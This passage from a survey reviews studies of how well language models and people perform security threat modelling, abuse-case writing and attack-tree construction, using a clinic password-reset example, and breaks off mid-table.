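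The later test, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), examined whether extra training on telecommunications or security texts helps. It covered eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, all from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 family or built on it. These are very small by the standards of late 2026. The researchers varied the examples, the prompt formatting and the randomness of the answers, which gave 52 configurations.

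Specialised training did not help consistently. Larger models generally did better. Examples raised the average score of three of the four model families by 9 to 17 points out of 100, but the smallest family gained nothing. The main score was F1, reduced in proportion to the share of invalid answers. By that score, only eight of the 52 configurations beat the 0.56 that a program would get by assigning every category to every threat.

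Smaller models often gave invalid answers, as many as 70% in one configuration. Some answers were empty, and others gave a label that contradicted the explanation next to it. One model produced the sentence "Spoofing is a Denial of Service threat", and another cited a standard that the researchers could not find. No answer expressed uncertainty. The invalid answers make the raw accuracy figures misleading. The highest accuracy in the first half of the experiment, 83%, came from a one-billion-parameter model that gave usable answers for only two of the six threats.

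These results are a reason not to use a very small model for threat modeling, though an organisation might want to use one to keep its designs on its own computers. They provide little evidence about the large models of 2026. Neither test provides much evidence about step-by-step reasoning either, because the prompts limited the models to listing categories "without any additional details or explanations", and the later test cut answers off at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. Pourhanifeh and colleagues recommend label-only answers because they are easier to score, but a model that reasons in its visible answer then has no chance to work out who the attacker is.

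### ACSE-Eval: threat models for cloud systems

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test in which models write whole threat models. It covers 100 systems that run on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. For each system, a security engineer drafted an architecture with an AI agent, and a software engineer checked that it was feasible. Two security engineers then wrote the reference threat model together, and another agent converted it to a standard format. A third agent wrote the infrastructure as code, which the team deployed and corrected until it worked. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the researchers excluded that model from the test. The experts' work took more than 2,500 hours, or about 25 per system.

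The systems range from simple web applications to systems spread across several regions, and some contain deliberate mistakes. The reference threats include both design flaws, such as no real trust boundaries inside a network, and narrower problems, such as a storage folder left open to the public. The test therefore measures more than design reasoning, although it starts from a description of a whole system.

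Munshi and colleagues gave six models the infrastructure code, with or without three worked examples, and with or without the code that draws the architecture diagram. Each ran three times. They compared the results with the reference using the categories in STRIDE, the OWASP Top 10, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. They also counted how many of the reference's CWE weakness types and how many of its AWS services each model named. The table gives each model's best result as a percentage of what was in the reference.

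| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK | CWE | AWS services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7 | 90.0 | 49.9 | 39.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4 | 89.1 | 47.4 | 37.9 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.7 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 34.2 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.8 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 27.9 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 62.4 | 27.4 | 25.4 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.6 | 40.5 | 19.3 | 16.9 | 24.3 |

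GPT-4.1 got all its best results when given both the examples and the diagram code. When models had only the infrastructure code, adding examples raised GPT-4o's STRIDE score from 60.9% to 78.8%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 96.2% to 92.6% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 56.8% to 32.3%. The diagram code made a modest difference to most models, which fits the idea that connections are hard to recover from infrastructure code alone. Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 53.4% of the services when it had the diagram code and 45.6% when it didn't.

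In the 98.7% score, a reference threat was probably counted as captured if the model listed a threat in the same category, so the score may not mean that the model found almost every threat the experts found. Munshi and colleagues describe the score as the proportion of reference threats that the model captured, but they give no rule for deciding when two differently worded threats are the same. They calculate the score separately for each set of categories, and they explain low ATT&CK scores as difficulty in classifying codes. Matching by category would also explain why GPT-4.1 captured nearly all the threats under STRIDE but only half under ATT&CK, which would be strange if a match required the same threat. STRIDE has only six categories, while OWASP has ten and ATT&CK has hundreds, so the same category is easiest to match under STRIDE.

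On that reading, a near-perfect STRIDE score is easy to get. Suppose the clinic's reference threat model lists the password reset under spoofing, and an AI model lists a stolen password under spoofing. The AI model would get credit for a match even though it missed the password reset flaw. The fixed rule from the start of this section would score 100%, since its 36 lines include all six categories. Its irrelevant lines would not lower the score, which measures only recall, and the study does not report precision. The 98.7% score shows that GPT-4.1 could read real infrastructure code and list, in the right format, the same broad kinds of threat as the experts. In early 2025, smaller models could not do that reliably.

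The low scores are ambiguous too. Two experts could describe the same attack with different ATT&CK techniques, so the score of 49.9% does not mean that GPT-4.1 missed half of the attacks. The score for AWS services is perhaps the most informative, because a list that leaves out a service is unlikely to include the threats to it. GPT-4.1 left out 44% of the services the experts named, so it is unlikely to have found nearly all of their threats.

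Munshi and colleagues also compared the text of the threat models with two measures. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 83.7 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored 78.7. Semantic similarity converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the two lists, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.825 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.823.

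These scores don't show whether the threats match. The semantic comparison covers the whole formatted document, so two threat models may score as similar partly because they share field names and standard phrases. GPT-4o's semantic score rose from 0.642 to 0.792 with three examples, and some of that rise may come from copying the layout. A sentence about a stolen password resembles one about a password read out over the phone, though the clinic would have to fix the two problems in different ways. The measures also rank the models differently. With examples and diagram code, GPT-4o's output was closer to the experts' text than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.805 against 0.756), but it named far fewer of the services the experts listed.

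Newer models have had an easier test. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) graded security reports that models wrote about case studies. Each report was meant to include an overview of the architecture and a list of rated threats. GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from August 2025, did best overall and met all the minimum criteria, while open models mostly fell short. But the grading guide's example of a threat list that falls below the minimum is one with fewer than five threats, so a report on the clinic could pass that part with five plausible threats and still not mention the password reset.

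## How AI threat lists compare with experts' lists and known vulnerabilities

Some researchers score an AI's threat list against a reference threat model, while others choose a system with known weaknesses and count how many the list covers. Language models have done poorly in one comparison with people's lists and well in one with known weaknesses. Either result is easier to interpret if we know how well people do the same task.

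### What people find and miss

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how well 57 computer science master's students applied STRIDE. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. They had a 50-page description of the system, seven and a half hours of lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish the work at home.

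To get a complete list for counting the threats each team missed, the researchers used Microsoft's catalogue of threat trees, which break each general kind of threat into more specific ones. Two security experts decided which entries applied to the newspaper system. A team got credit for a threat if it matched a catalogue entry, was possible under the stated assumptions and described a realistic attack. Any applicable entry missing from a team's report counted as a miss.

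The average team listed 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams did worst on denial of service, missing almost three threats for every one they found. About half of the repudiation threats they listed were incorrect, often because the attack they described was too vague or unrealistic.

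The student teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 when the time for writing them up was included. Teams that rated the listing step as harder found more threats, but teams that spent longer did not. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that being aware of the difficulty may lead to better results. They also had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed.

In the third year, 16 other students analysed a version of the system that already had login and permission checks. They drew much larger diagrams and found only 0.5 correct threats per hour, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31. Their incomplete lists were still useful. Before using STRIDE, all four teams had assumed the system would have some way of identifying its users. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, session timeouts and monitoring of login attempts.

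The recall figures depend on the catalogue. The researchers could not count a threat outside it as missed, and their rule also prevented them from counting it as correct. For example, a student who noticed that the clinic prints dates of birth on its letters would have had to link this to a catalogue entry for it to count.

Going through the diagram in a different way may not help much. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students apply STRIDE either to each element or to each interaction between elements. The groups did not differ significantly in precision or in correct threats per hour, but this does not show that the variants are equivalent. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma did not measure.

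Professionals work faster than the students did. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed 15 people at two automotive companies. At a large vehicle manufacturer, most participants had security training, and they analysed an app for updating truck software. At a smaller company that develops autonomous driving, the participants knew their system well but were mostly security novices, and they analysed a simulator for testing components. At each company, one team used STRIDE and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant that concentrates on the most important assets.

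The novices found about 5.6 correct threats per hour, and the experienced teams found 2.6 to 3. But high-priority threats made up 33% and 62% of the experienced teams' correct entries, compared with 15% and 47% of the novices'. The experienced teams spent more time arguing about whether an attack was feasible, and discarded many threats as a result. Counting correct threats would have ranked the novices above the experienced teams. Such a count could also overrate a language model, which can write a long list of correct but minor threats in a few minutes.

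### How far experts agree

Two professional teams analysed each system in the automotive study, so their lists can also be compared with each other. Tuma and colleagues counted a threat as common to both teams if the entries agreed on the place in the diagram, the category and the description. The last column of the table gives each team's recall, calculated from these counts, with the other team's correct threats as the reference.

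| Company | Correct threats, STRIDE team | Correct threats, eSTRIDE team | Found by both | Recall against the other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle manufacturer | 12 | 13 | 6 | 46% and 50% |
| Autonomous driving company | 40 | 32 | 14 | 44% and 35% |

So professionals at the same company, working from the same documents, would have scored between 35% and 50% against each other. At least half of each team's entries would have looked like false alarms, even though every threat in this calculation was correct.

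Some of the gap comes from the techniques, since eSTRIDE deliberately skips less important parts of the system. The teams agreed more on high-priority threats. At the vehicle manufacturer, the eSTRIDE team found all four that the STRIDE team found, plus four more. At the other company, one team listed six high-priority threats and the other listed 15, with four in common. Some differences came from judgment, as in several cases where one team listed an attack that the other had discussed and dismissed as infeasible.

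A larger study at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had similar results. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, reports that more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals, applied three methods to a drone and an aircraft maintenance app. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Results with STRIDE varied greatly from team to team. Teams were more consistent when they imagined particular attackers and their motives, but this method covered a narrower range of threats.

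Experts also disagree about the importance of threats. In the 2013 paper *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, 39 security experts ranked the same routes of attack. The paper describes the variation between their rankings as undesirable for anyone trying to give consistent advice. Averaging the rankings made the advice more consistent. In the automotive study, the experienced STRIDE team gave 73% of its threats the same priority as the researchers did, compared with only 32% for the novice team.

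An AI that found half the threats on one expert team's list might therefore be doing as well as a second expert team. To find out, researchers would have to score a second team against the same list with the same matching rule.

### Six AI tools compared with novices and experts

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested six tools based on language models on two complex systems that involve biometric authentication, which recognises people by physical features such as a face or a fingerprint. The study compared the 56 threat models the tools produced with four baselines representing the work of novice and expert human threat modelers. Separating novices from experts is useful because an AI that matches only a novice's list could help a team with no security staff, but would add little for a team that already has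 an expert.

Comparing 56 threat models with four baselines by hand would be slow and hard to repeat, so the researchers automated most of it with sentence transformers, which score semantic similarity. Munshi and colleagues applied the same measure to whole documents. Here a program can pair each AI threat with the closest human threat, so shared headings and layout are less likely to raise the score.

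This kind of matching can pair threats that are different or miss pairs that are the same. Suppose an expert's list for the clinic contains the entry in the first row below.

| Source | Threat | Same flaw as the expert's? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | A caller gives a patient's date of birth and receives a new password | |
| AI | An attacker impersonates a patient and gets into their account | No, the password reset is missing |
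| AI | Anyone who finds an appointment letter can have the support desk unlock the account | Yes, in other words |

A program might accept the impersonation entry because its general meaning is close to that of the expert's entry, and reject the one about the letter because it shares few words with the expert's. Raising the similarity required for a match removes some wrong matches but also some right ones. People also sometimes write very short entries, which are harder to match. In the automotive study, one experienced team had 15 entries marked as incorrect, 13 of them because the team had written too little to assess.

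The threats the AI tools identified were somewhat similar to the ones people had documented, but Mollaeefar and colleagues describe the tools' relative performance as low. The tools did particularly badly on expert-level threats. Disagreement among experts could partly explain the low performance, but it does not easily explain why expert-level threats were the hardest.

A more likely reason is that many of the threats a beginner finds are general and appear often in models' training text. In a face recognition system, for example, a beginner may well think of someone holding up a photograph. An expert might ask what happens when a user's face no longer matches and staff have to register a new one. That threat, like the one in the clinic's password reset, depends on how the organisation handles exceptions.

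In this benchmark, the tools' prompting methods affected their performance about as much as the model's reasoning ability did. These methods included giving the model worked examples, supplying background knowledge in advance and telling it to act in a particular role. A tool's low score could therefore come from its prompts, the model or both. The models were no newer than 2025. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the tools would probably do better with one from late 2026, though the study gives no way to estimate by how much.

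### GPT-5 and two deliberately vulnerable applications

Experts can disagree, work at different levels of detail or miss threats. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) therefore compared results with known vulnerabilities instead of experts' lists. They used two applications that developers had deliberately built with weaknesses so that people could practise security testing. AzureGoat, which runs on Microsoft's cloud service, had 7 known vulnerabilities in the test. VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer support feature, had 63.

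The researchers tested ThreMoLIA, a tool they are developing with the telecommunications company Ericsson. It looks up relevant entries in threat catalogues, combines them with the system's design documents in a prompt, and has a language model list threats. A language model then checks the list and removes any made-up threats. The researchers used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and compared ThreMoLIA with Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool.

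Both tools received an architecture diagram, a data flow diagram and descriptions, but did not see any code or the list of vulnerabilities. An expert then marked a vulnerability as covered if at least one listed threat described it or the condition that would let someone exploit it. In the VulnBank test, the researchers also gave ThreMoLIA further project documentation in two stages.

| Application | Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered | Share |
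|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA with GPT-5 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA with GPT-5, data flow diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA with GPT-5, some documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA with GPT-5, more documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA with GPT-5, the two lists above merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |
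| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |

Together, the two lists with documentation covered 58 vulnerabilities. Six were only on the list with some documentation and four were only on the list with more, so 48 must have been on both. Merging the lists therefore helped, as merging two human teams' lists would, but it also gave readers more to read. Adamov and colleagues point out that the merged result is not directly comparable to a single run of Microsoft's tool. The fairest comparison in the table is probably 46 against 35, because both tools worked from the diagram without the extra documentation.

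Microsoft's tool covered every vulnerability in session management and in the part of the application that runs in the user's browser. It missed all ten vulnerabilities in the AI support feature, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten. ThreMoLIA also did better outside that feature, where its merged list covered 48 of the 53 vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered 35.

Some of that advantage may come from the catalogues rather than from GPT-5. ThreMoLIA can look up OWASP's list of risks for applications that use language models, so it already had a description of typical weaknesses in an AI support feature. A rule-based tool with the same catalogue might also have found some of those weaknesses. The experiment did not test such a tool, or GPT-5 without the catalogues, so it cannot show how much GPT-5 and the catalogues each contributed.

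The scores don't measure how many threats a person would have to read. Coverage works like recall, so irrelevant entries don't lower a tool's score. The researchers argue that a threat without a matching vulnerability can still be valid, because there is no limit to the number of valid threats. This is reasonable, but it means a team could not tell from these results whether a list that covered 58 vulnerabilities had 80 entries or 800.

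The researchers acknowledge that matching a threat to a vulnerability also takes judgment, and they were testing their own tool. A generous judge could decide that "an attacker sends malicious input to the database" covers several different weaknesses. Human judges can be consistent when they have clear rules. In the student study, the two experts disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed, using a detailed catalogue and three conditions that defined a correct threat.

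GPT-5 may also have seen the applications before, since both are public and people have written about their weaknesses. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but the model could still recognise an unusual combination of components.

### Predicting mistakes without seeing the code

AzureGoat's vulnerabilities include NoSQL injection, which is similar to the mistake in the clinic's search box but affects a different type of database. A tool given only diagrams can detect that user input reaches a database and warn that the input might contain commands, but it can't determine whether a programmer made this mistake. The warning counted as a success in AzureGoat because a developer had put the vulnerability there. The tool could have produced the same warning for an application that handled its input safely.

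Such a warning is still useful to a team that has not written the code yet. But the high coverage mainly shows that GPT-5, with its catalogues, is good at predicting which common mistakes a certain kind of application might contain, which is a different skill from finding a weakness in the intended design. VulnBank also includes weaknesses in authentication and in the bank's business rules, some of which may be design flaws. ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all nine weaknesses in authentication and authorization, which suggests it can do more than list coding errors.

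A list of known vulnerabilities is more reliable than an expert's list in one respect, because every entry is a weakness the system has. But it contains only weaknesses that somebody planted or has already found. In these applications, they are in software and cloud settings, where people can practise attacking them. The list would not normally include an organisation's unsafe habits, such as reading out passwords over the phone.

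### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The low performance reported in the biometric study and the high coverage reported with GPT-5 could both be accurate, because the studies differ in almost every way.

| | Mollaeefar and colleagues | Adamov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | From 2025 or earlier, in six tools | GPT-5, in one tool |
| Yardstick | Threats that novices and experts listed | Vulnerabilities known to exist |
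| Matching | Mostly automatic, by similarity of sentences | An expert's judgment |
| Systems | Two biometric authentication cases | Two applications for security practice |
| Hardest part | Expert-level threats | Five bank vulnerabilities missing even from the merged list |

The same threat list can score very differently depending on the yardstick. Suppose an AI lists three threats to the clinic: SQL injection in the search box, a patient who changes the number in a web address to see someone else's results, and a stolen password. The table below scores this list against two invented yardsticks.

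| Yardstick | What it contains | Found by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | SQL injection in the search box; missing check on the results page | 2 of 2 |
| An expert's list | Password reset by date of birth; SMS provider's staff reading specialists' names; a script that books every slot; missing check on the results page | 1 of 4 |

The same list scores 100% on one test and 25% on the other, and both scores are correct. The list would help the clinic avoid two serious implementation bugs but not the password reset flaw.

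The expert's list in this example also omits a real threat, the SQL injection. Mead faced the same problem of incomplete reference lists when teams reported kinds of threat missing from the professionals' set, and noted that these might be false positives or just unusual. *Beyond Words*, a 2024 study, addresses the problem more directly. Three human experts and several language models judged the same 357 samples from finished risk assessments. The researchers allowed for threats that the original assessors had overlooked, which they call "hidden risks", and used an extended set of reference answers alongside the original one. Human reviewers also examined the answers, and the researchers measured how much the reviewers agreed.

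Researchers could also improve the vulnerability tests by planting design flaws as well as bugs. In a version of the clinic example, they might describe the phone procedure in a staff manual and put a sample appointment letter in a separate document. An AI would have to connect the two, and a judge could check whether it named the date of birth as the weak point. They could also score several human teams on the same material to see whether the task was reasonable.

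Individual practitioners have informally tested newer models than most of the published benchmarks used. In *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, xvnpw (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview a deliberately incomplete description of a fictional nutrition service. The blogger, who had tested earlier models in the same way, called the result "the most impressive threat model I've seen to date" and accepted the threats it listed as valid. However, this was one person's judgment of one system, and the model may have trained on the blogger's own published examples. The blogger also didn't compare the output with a separate list of threats, so the review doesn't show what the model missed.

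Shostack was much less impressed by an AI-written threat model in a 2026 article about GPT-5.4's capabilities. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, he called it bad and out of date, but credible enough to convince a non-expert. He objected partly to its method, because it starts with assets and likely attackers rather than with what the team is working on.

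## Writing abuse cases and attack trees

An entry in a threat list is often a single line, such as "someone impersonates a patient". The clinic can't act on it until someone works out who would do this, what steps they would take and what harm would follow. An abuse case records this as a short account, and an attack tree as a diagram of steps and alternatives. Articles from 1999 spread both ideas.

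### Describing how someone misuses a system

Programmers were already writing use cases, which describe how someone uses a system to do something, such as check a balance at a cash machine. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox adapted use cases to describe attacks, because programmers without security training found the mathematical security models of the time hard to follow. They define an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or someone else with a stake in the system. The interaction has to end in actual harm, so an attacker seeing a secret key isn't enough unless the attacker then does something harmful with it, such as publishing it.

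McDermott and Fox also ask that an abuse case state the least privilege needed to do the damage. An attacker who controls the whole server can do anything, so an abuse case that assumes such control doesn't show designers which weaker attacks to prevent. In their example, a university's online security lab, a student might copy another student's solution. They give this attacker a separate role, Malicious Student. They also recommend describing each attacker's resources, skills and long-term goals.

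Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, provide a template for writing misuse cases, which are nearly the same as abuse cases. One field lists assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the attack to work, so making any of them false prevents it. Another links the attack to the organisation's own business rules, and filling it in may reveal that a rule is too weak. The scope can be the entire business, including what outsiders say to staff. They also point out that attackers can carry out many threats largely through a system's normal functions.

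These fields suit the clinic's password reset well:

| Field | Abuse case: password reset by phone |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A patient's former partner, with no technical skill |
| Goal | To read the patient's test results |
| Privilege needed | None, not even an account |
| Assumptions | The attacker has seen an appointment letter. Agents accept a name and date of birth as proof of identity. |
| Steps | The attacker phones the support desk, says they have forgotten the password, gives the patient's name and date of birth, writes down the temporary password and signs in. |
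| Harm | The attacker learns about the patient's health, and the patient can no longer sign in. |
| Business rule | Agents reset the password of any caller whose details match the record. |
| Scope | The whole clinic, including its post and phone calls |

The weakness appears in the business rule. An author who considered only the software would have had no reason to write down the first assumption.

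### Turning the account into a tree

Schneier (1999) argues in *Attack Trees* that the word "security" means little without questions such as "Secure from whom?" In an attack tree, the attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below are ways to reach it. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but all of them at an AND node.

A team can also estimate the resources an attacker needs for each of the lowest steps. An OR node then requires as much as its least demanding branch, and an AND node requires the sum of its branches. The tree below measures resources in minutes of the attacker's time, using invented figures.

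```
Read a patient's test results                            OR
|-- A. Sign in with the patient's own password           OR
|   |-- A1. Trick the patient with a fake login page     300
|   `-- A2. Buy the password from an old data leak       120
`-- B. Get a new password from the support desk          AND
    |-- B1. Learn the patient's date of birth            OR
    |   |-- B1a. Read an appointment letter                5
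    |   `-- B1b. Find a birthday post on social media     30
    |-- B2. Phone the desk and ask for a reset            10
    `-- B3. Sign in before the patient notices             1
```

Branch B takes 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 minutes and branch A takes 120, so a sensible attacker phones the support desk. If the clinic stops printing dates of birth on its letters, it removes B1a. The attacker then turns to social media, and branch B takes 41 minutes, which is still the fastest route.

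Making callers read back a code sent to the phone on record would instead add a fourth requirement to the AND node. If getting the code takes 600 minutes, branch B takes 616, and the fastest attack becomes using a leaked password, which takes 120. The first repair closes one of several alternatives, while the second adds a step that every caller has to complete. This difference is easier to see in the tree than in a written account. However, the calculation covers only the branches that somebody thought to draw.

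### Generic requirements from people and models

There is little published evidence on how well language models write abuse cases. Most relevant studies test models on related tasks, such as writing security requirements, drawing chains of attack steps or finding ways to break an application's rules.

People often write poor misuse cases too. *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, by Torabi Dashti and Radomirović, describes "orphan" misuse cases, which largely ignore the system and end in empty advice. One way to spot an orphan is to replace the clinic with a restaurant and see whether the misuse case still fits. "An attacker steals a password, so use strong authentication" fits both, but the account of the appointment letter fits only the clinic.

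GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote requirements with the same fault. *Incorporating Verification Standards for Security Requirements Generation from Functional Specifications* (2025) gives an example from a smart card specification. One rule made application suppliers responsible for meeting the card issuer's security standards. From this, GPT-4 produced a requirement that applications be able to detect and respond to security incidents promptly. According to the paper, even junior engineers could offer similar answers.

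Newer models did better when researchers gave them more information. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) asked five models (Kimi K2.5, Sonar, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) for the security requirements of a cyber range, a platform where people practise attacks and defences. Each model received seven security objectives, eight sets of stakeholder needs and a description of the architecture, and answered once. The researchers merged the 84 requirements into 27, which five security experts rated.

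| Criterion | Share of 135 expert ratings |
|---|---|
| Necessary | 98.5% |
| Clear | 87.4% |
| Complete | 85.2% |
| Feasible | 78.5% |
| Testable | 44.4% |
| Rejected | 0.7% |

All five models proposed the core requirements, such as encryption and keeping teams apart. Nine of the 27 requirements came from only one model each, including four from Gemini and four from Sonar, so asking several models broadened the list.

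The low figure for testability matters for a system like the clinic's. "Support staff shall verify the identity of callers" is necessary, clear and feasible, but the clinic could reasonably claim to meet it already by asking for a date of birth. A better requirement would state what must never happen. For example, staff could make a phone call to test the requirement that someone who knows only what is printed on a letter must not obtain a password.

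The high ratings are weaker evidence that models can think of new abuses. The researchers had already written the objectives, such as preventing teams from interfering with each other, and the models turned these into requirements. When Kimi K2.5 proposed a requirement about availability, the researchers discarded it because no objective covered availability. The experts also rated a list that people had cleaned up, and they had no independent list to check it against for omissions.

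### Finding ways to break an application's rules

An abuse case often depends on a rule specific to one application. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can find violations of such rules in real software. Its benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 business-logic vulnerabilities that became public between January 2025 and March 2026.

One of them was in Graylog, a log management program. Users with read-only access were allowed to create access tokens for their own accounts. The program took the token owner's name from the request but checked only whether the requester was allowed to create tokens. A read-only user could therefore create a token in an administrator's name and act as that administrator. The request looked like any other and was an attack only because the requester had no right to create a token for that administrator.

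The researchers removed product names and other identifying details so that agents couldn't just recall a published vulnerability. Each agent tried once with access to only the running application and once with access to the source code as well. It had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. A hidden program checked whether the agent had caused the specific violation.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23.11% of attempts. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 vulnerabilities. Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11.11% to 18.06%. On a sample of 20 vulnerabilities, restoring the software's name raised the average from 21.25% to 40.83%. This suggests that scores on well-known software partly reflect memorization, which would not help with the clinic's system because it has no published history.

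Giving the agents more time helped little. The researchers chose ten vulnerabilities that no agent had found and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Eight of the 160 scheduled attempts succeeded, four of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest model in this part of the study, GPT-6 Astra, has no result because its provider's safeguards blocked every attempt.

The most common reason for failure, at 34.59%, was that the agent did not work out who should be barred from doing what, to which object and under what conditions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share was 59.1%. In Gitea, a program for hosting code, a collaborator with read-only access could obtain an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea but did not identify the release as unpublished, so it did not test whether the collaborator could get it.

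Writing an abuse case also involves inferring unstated rules, so this weakness probably applies there too. The overall success rate is a less direct guide because the agents had to carry out each attack, which someone writing an abuse case at the design stage doesn't have to do. Problems such as repeating fruitless requests or losing track of accounts they needed caused 24.24% of failures. The benchmark also gave no credit for finding real weaknesses other than the chosen one.

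The benchmark was easier than the clinic's problem in one important way, though. Graylog's developers had a rule about tokens, and the program broke it. The clinic's agents follow the rules when they reset a password, so finding that flaw means recognising that the clinic has the wrong rule.

A tool can look for missing rules by comparing similar systems. *LogicScan* (2026) does this for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often control money. It uses a language model to extract business rules from projects already in use, then checks whether a new contract lacks them. It reached an F1 of 85.2%. A comparable tool for clinics might detect that other clinics ask callers for more than a date of birth, but not if most clinics also asked only for that.

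### Models can miss the middle of an attack

Models can draw coherent attack trees, but the trees still need an expert's supervision, according to an evaluation by Gadyatskaya that Betancourt Alonso summarises in *Resilient DevSecOps* (2026). *SynAT* (2026) limits how much the model invents by building trees from developers' online security discussions, using GPT-3 to pick out the relevant sentences. But these trees can contain only attacks that somebody has already discussed.

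*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of an attack an AI model gets right. Eight models drew attack graphs for four real attacks on cars. An attack graph is like an attack tree, except that separate paths can join. Each model made ten attempts at each attack, for 320 in total. The researchers gave the models a database of attacks with the one under test removed, and withheld the car's make and model.

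The main score, out of 100, gave no credit for steps after the first one that could not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 64.8, Gemini 3 Flash 56.3 and GPT-5.2 55.9, while the five open-weight models averaged 39.2. Across all eight models, the graphs covered 95% of the reference steps for getting into the car's systems and 99% of those for the final effect on the car. They covered only 15% of the steps for running the attacker's code and 33% for communicating with it afterwards.

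Some of the missing steps depended on file names or software libraries found only in one car, which a designer could not know either before the code exists. But a similar gap at the clinic would be serious. A model could easily write that an attacker impersonates a patient and then reads their results, but omit the step between these that the clinic needs to fix, in which the attacker gets the patient's date of birth from a letter.

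The scores warrant some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the judge and the highest-scoring model. Removing the database changed the scores by less than 1.2 points, so the models relied mostly on what they had learned in training. All four attacks were well documented, so the training data may have included accounts of them.

### How ThreatForest builds its trees

ThreatForest, developed at Amazon, combines several of these tasks. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

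The tool first scans a code repository, including its file structure, lists of software dependencies and infrastructure as code. A language model then writes a description of the system, which the user can correct. Next, an interviewer agent asks how close the project is to deployment, followed by questions that the model chooses. The clinic could mention its phone procedure here, but only if the model asked about it or the user saw that it mattered. Leo and colleagues did not measure how much the interview improves the results.

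Next, the model writes threat statements that follow a fixed pattern. Each one names an actor, the access or knowledge they have, what they do, its impact and the final consequence. This is close to an abuse case in one sentence. For the clinic, it might read:

```
A former partner with a patient's appointment letter can obtain a
temporary password by phone, which leads to control of the patient's
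account, resulting in disclosure of test results.
```

The user then reviews the threats and checks whether any are missing. Next, ThreatForest runs a separate process for each threat in parallel, in which the model draws an attack tree. A conventional program then matches every step in the tree to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods. It uses text embeddings to pick the entry closest in meaning to the step.

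The model writes mitigations last, using the system description, the attack tree and the matched techniques. In the paper's example, an insider with permission to query a chatbot's database extracts personal data from past conversations. The mitigation limits each program's permissions to the tables it needs and restricts where requests may come from. That is much more useful than advice to "control access", because an engineer could implement it directly.

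Conventional programs check the output after each stage. They reject a threat that names a component missing from the system description, a tree with broken links between steps, or a mitigation for a technique that doesn't exist. The agent that produced the output then tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they cannot detect mistakes in well-formed output. A tree for the password reset that contained only password guessing would pass all of them.

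### More steps or better ones

Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications, including a travel booking service and a healthcare analytics system. They also gave the same model the whole task in a single call, with the same repository-reading tools but no separate agents, automatic checks or embeddings. A panel of language models scored both versions on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable, 0.75 good and 1 excellent. For technique mapping, the score is the share of matches the panel found defensible.

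| | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
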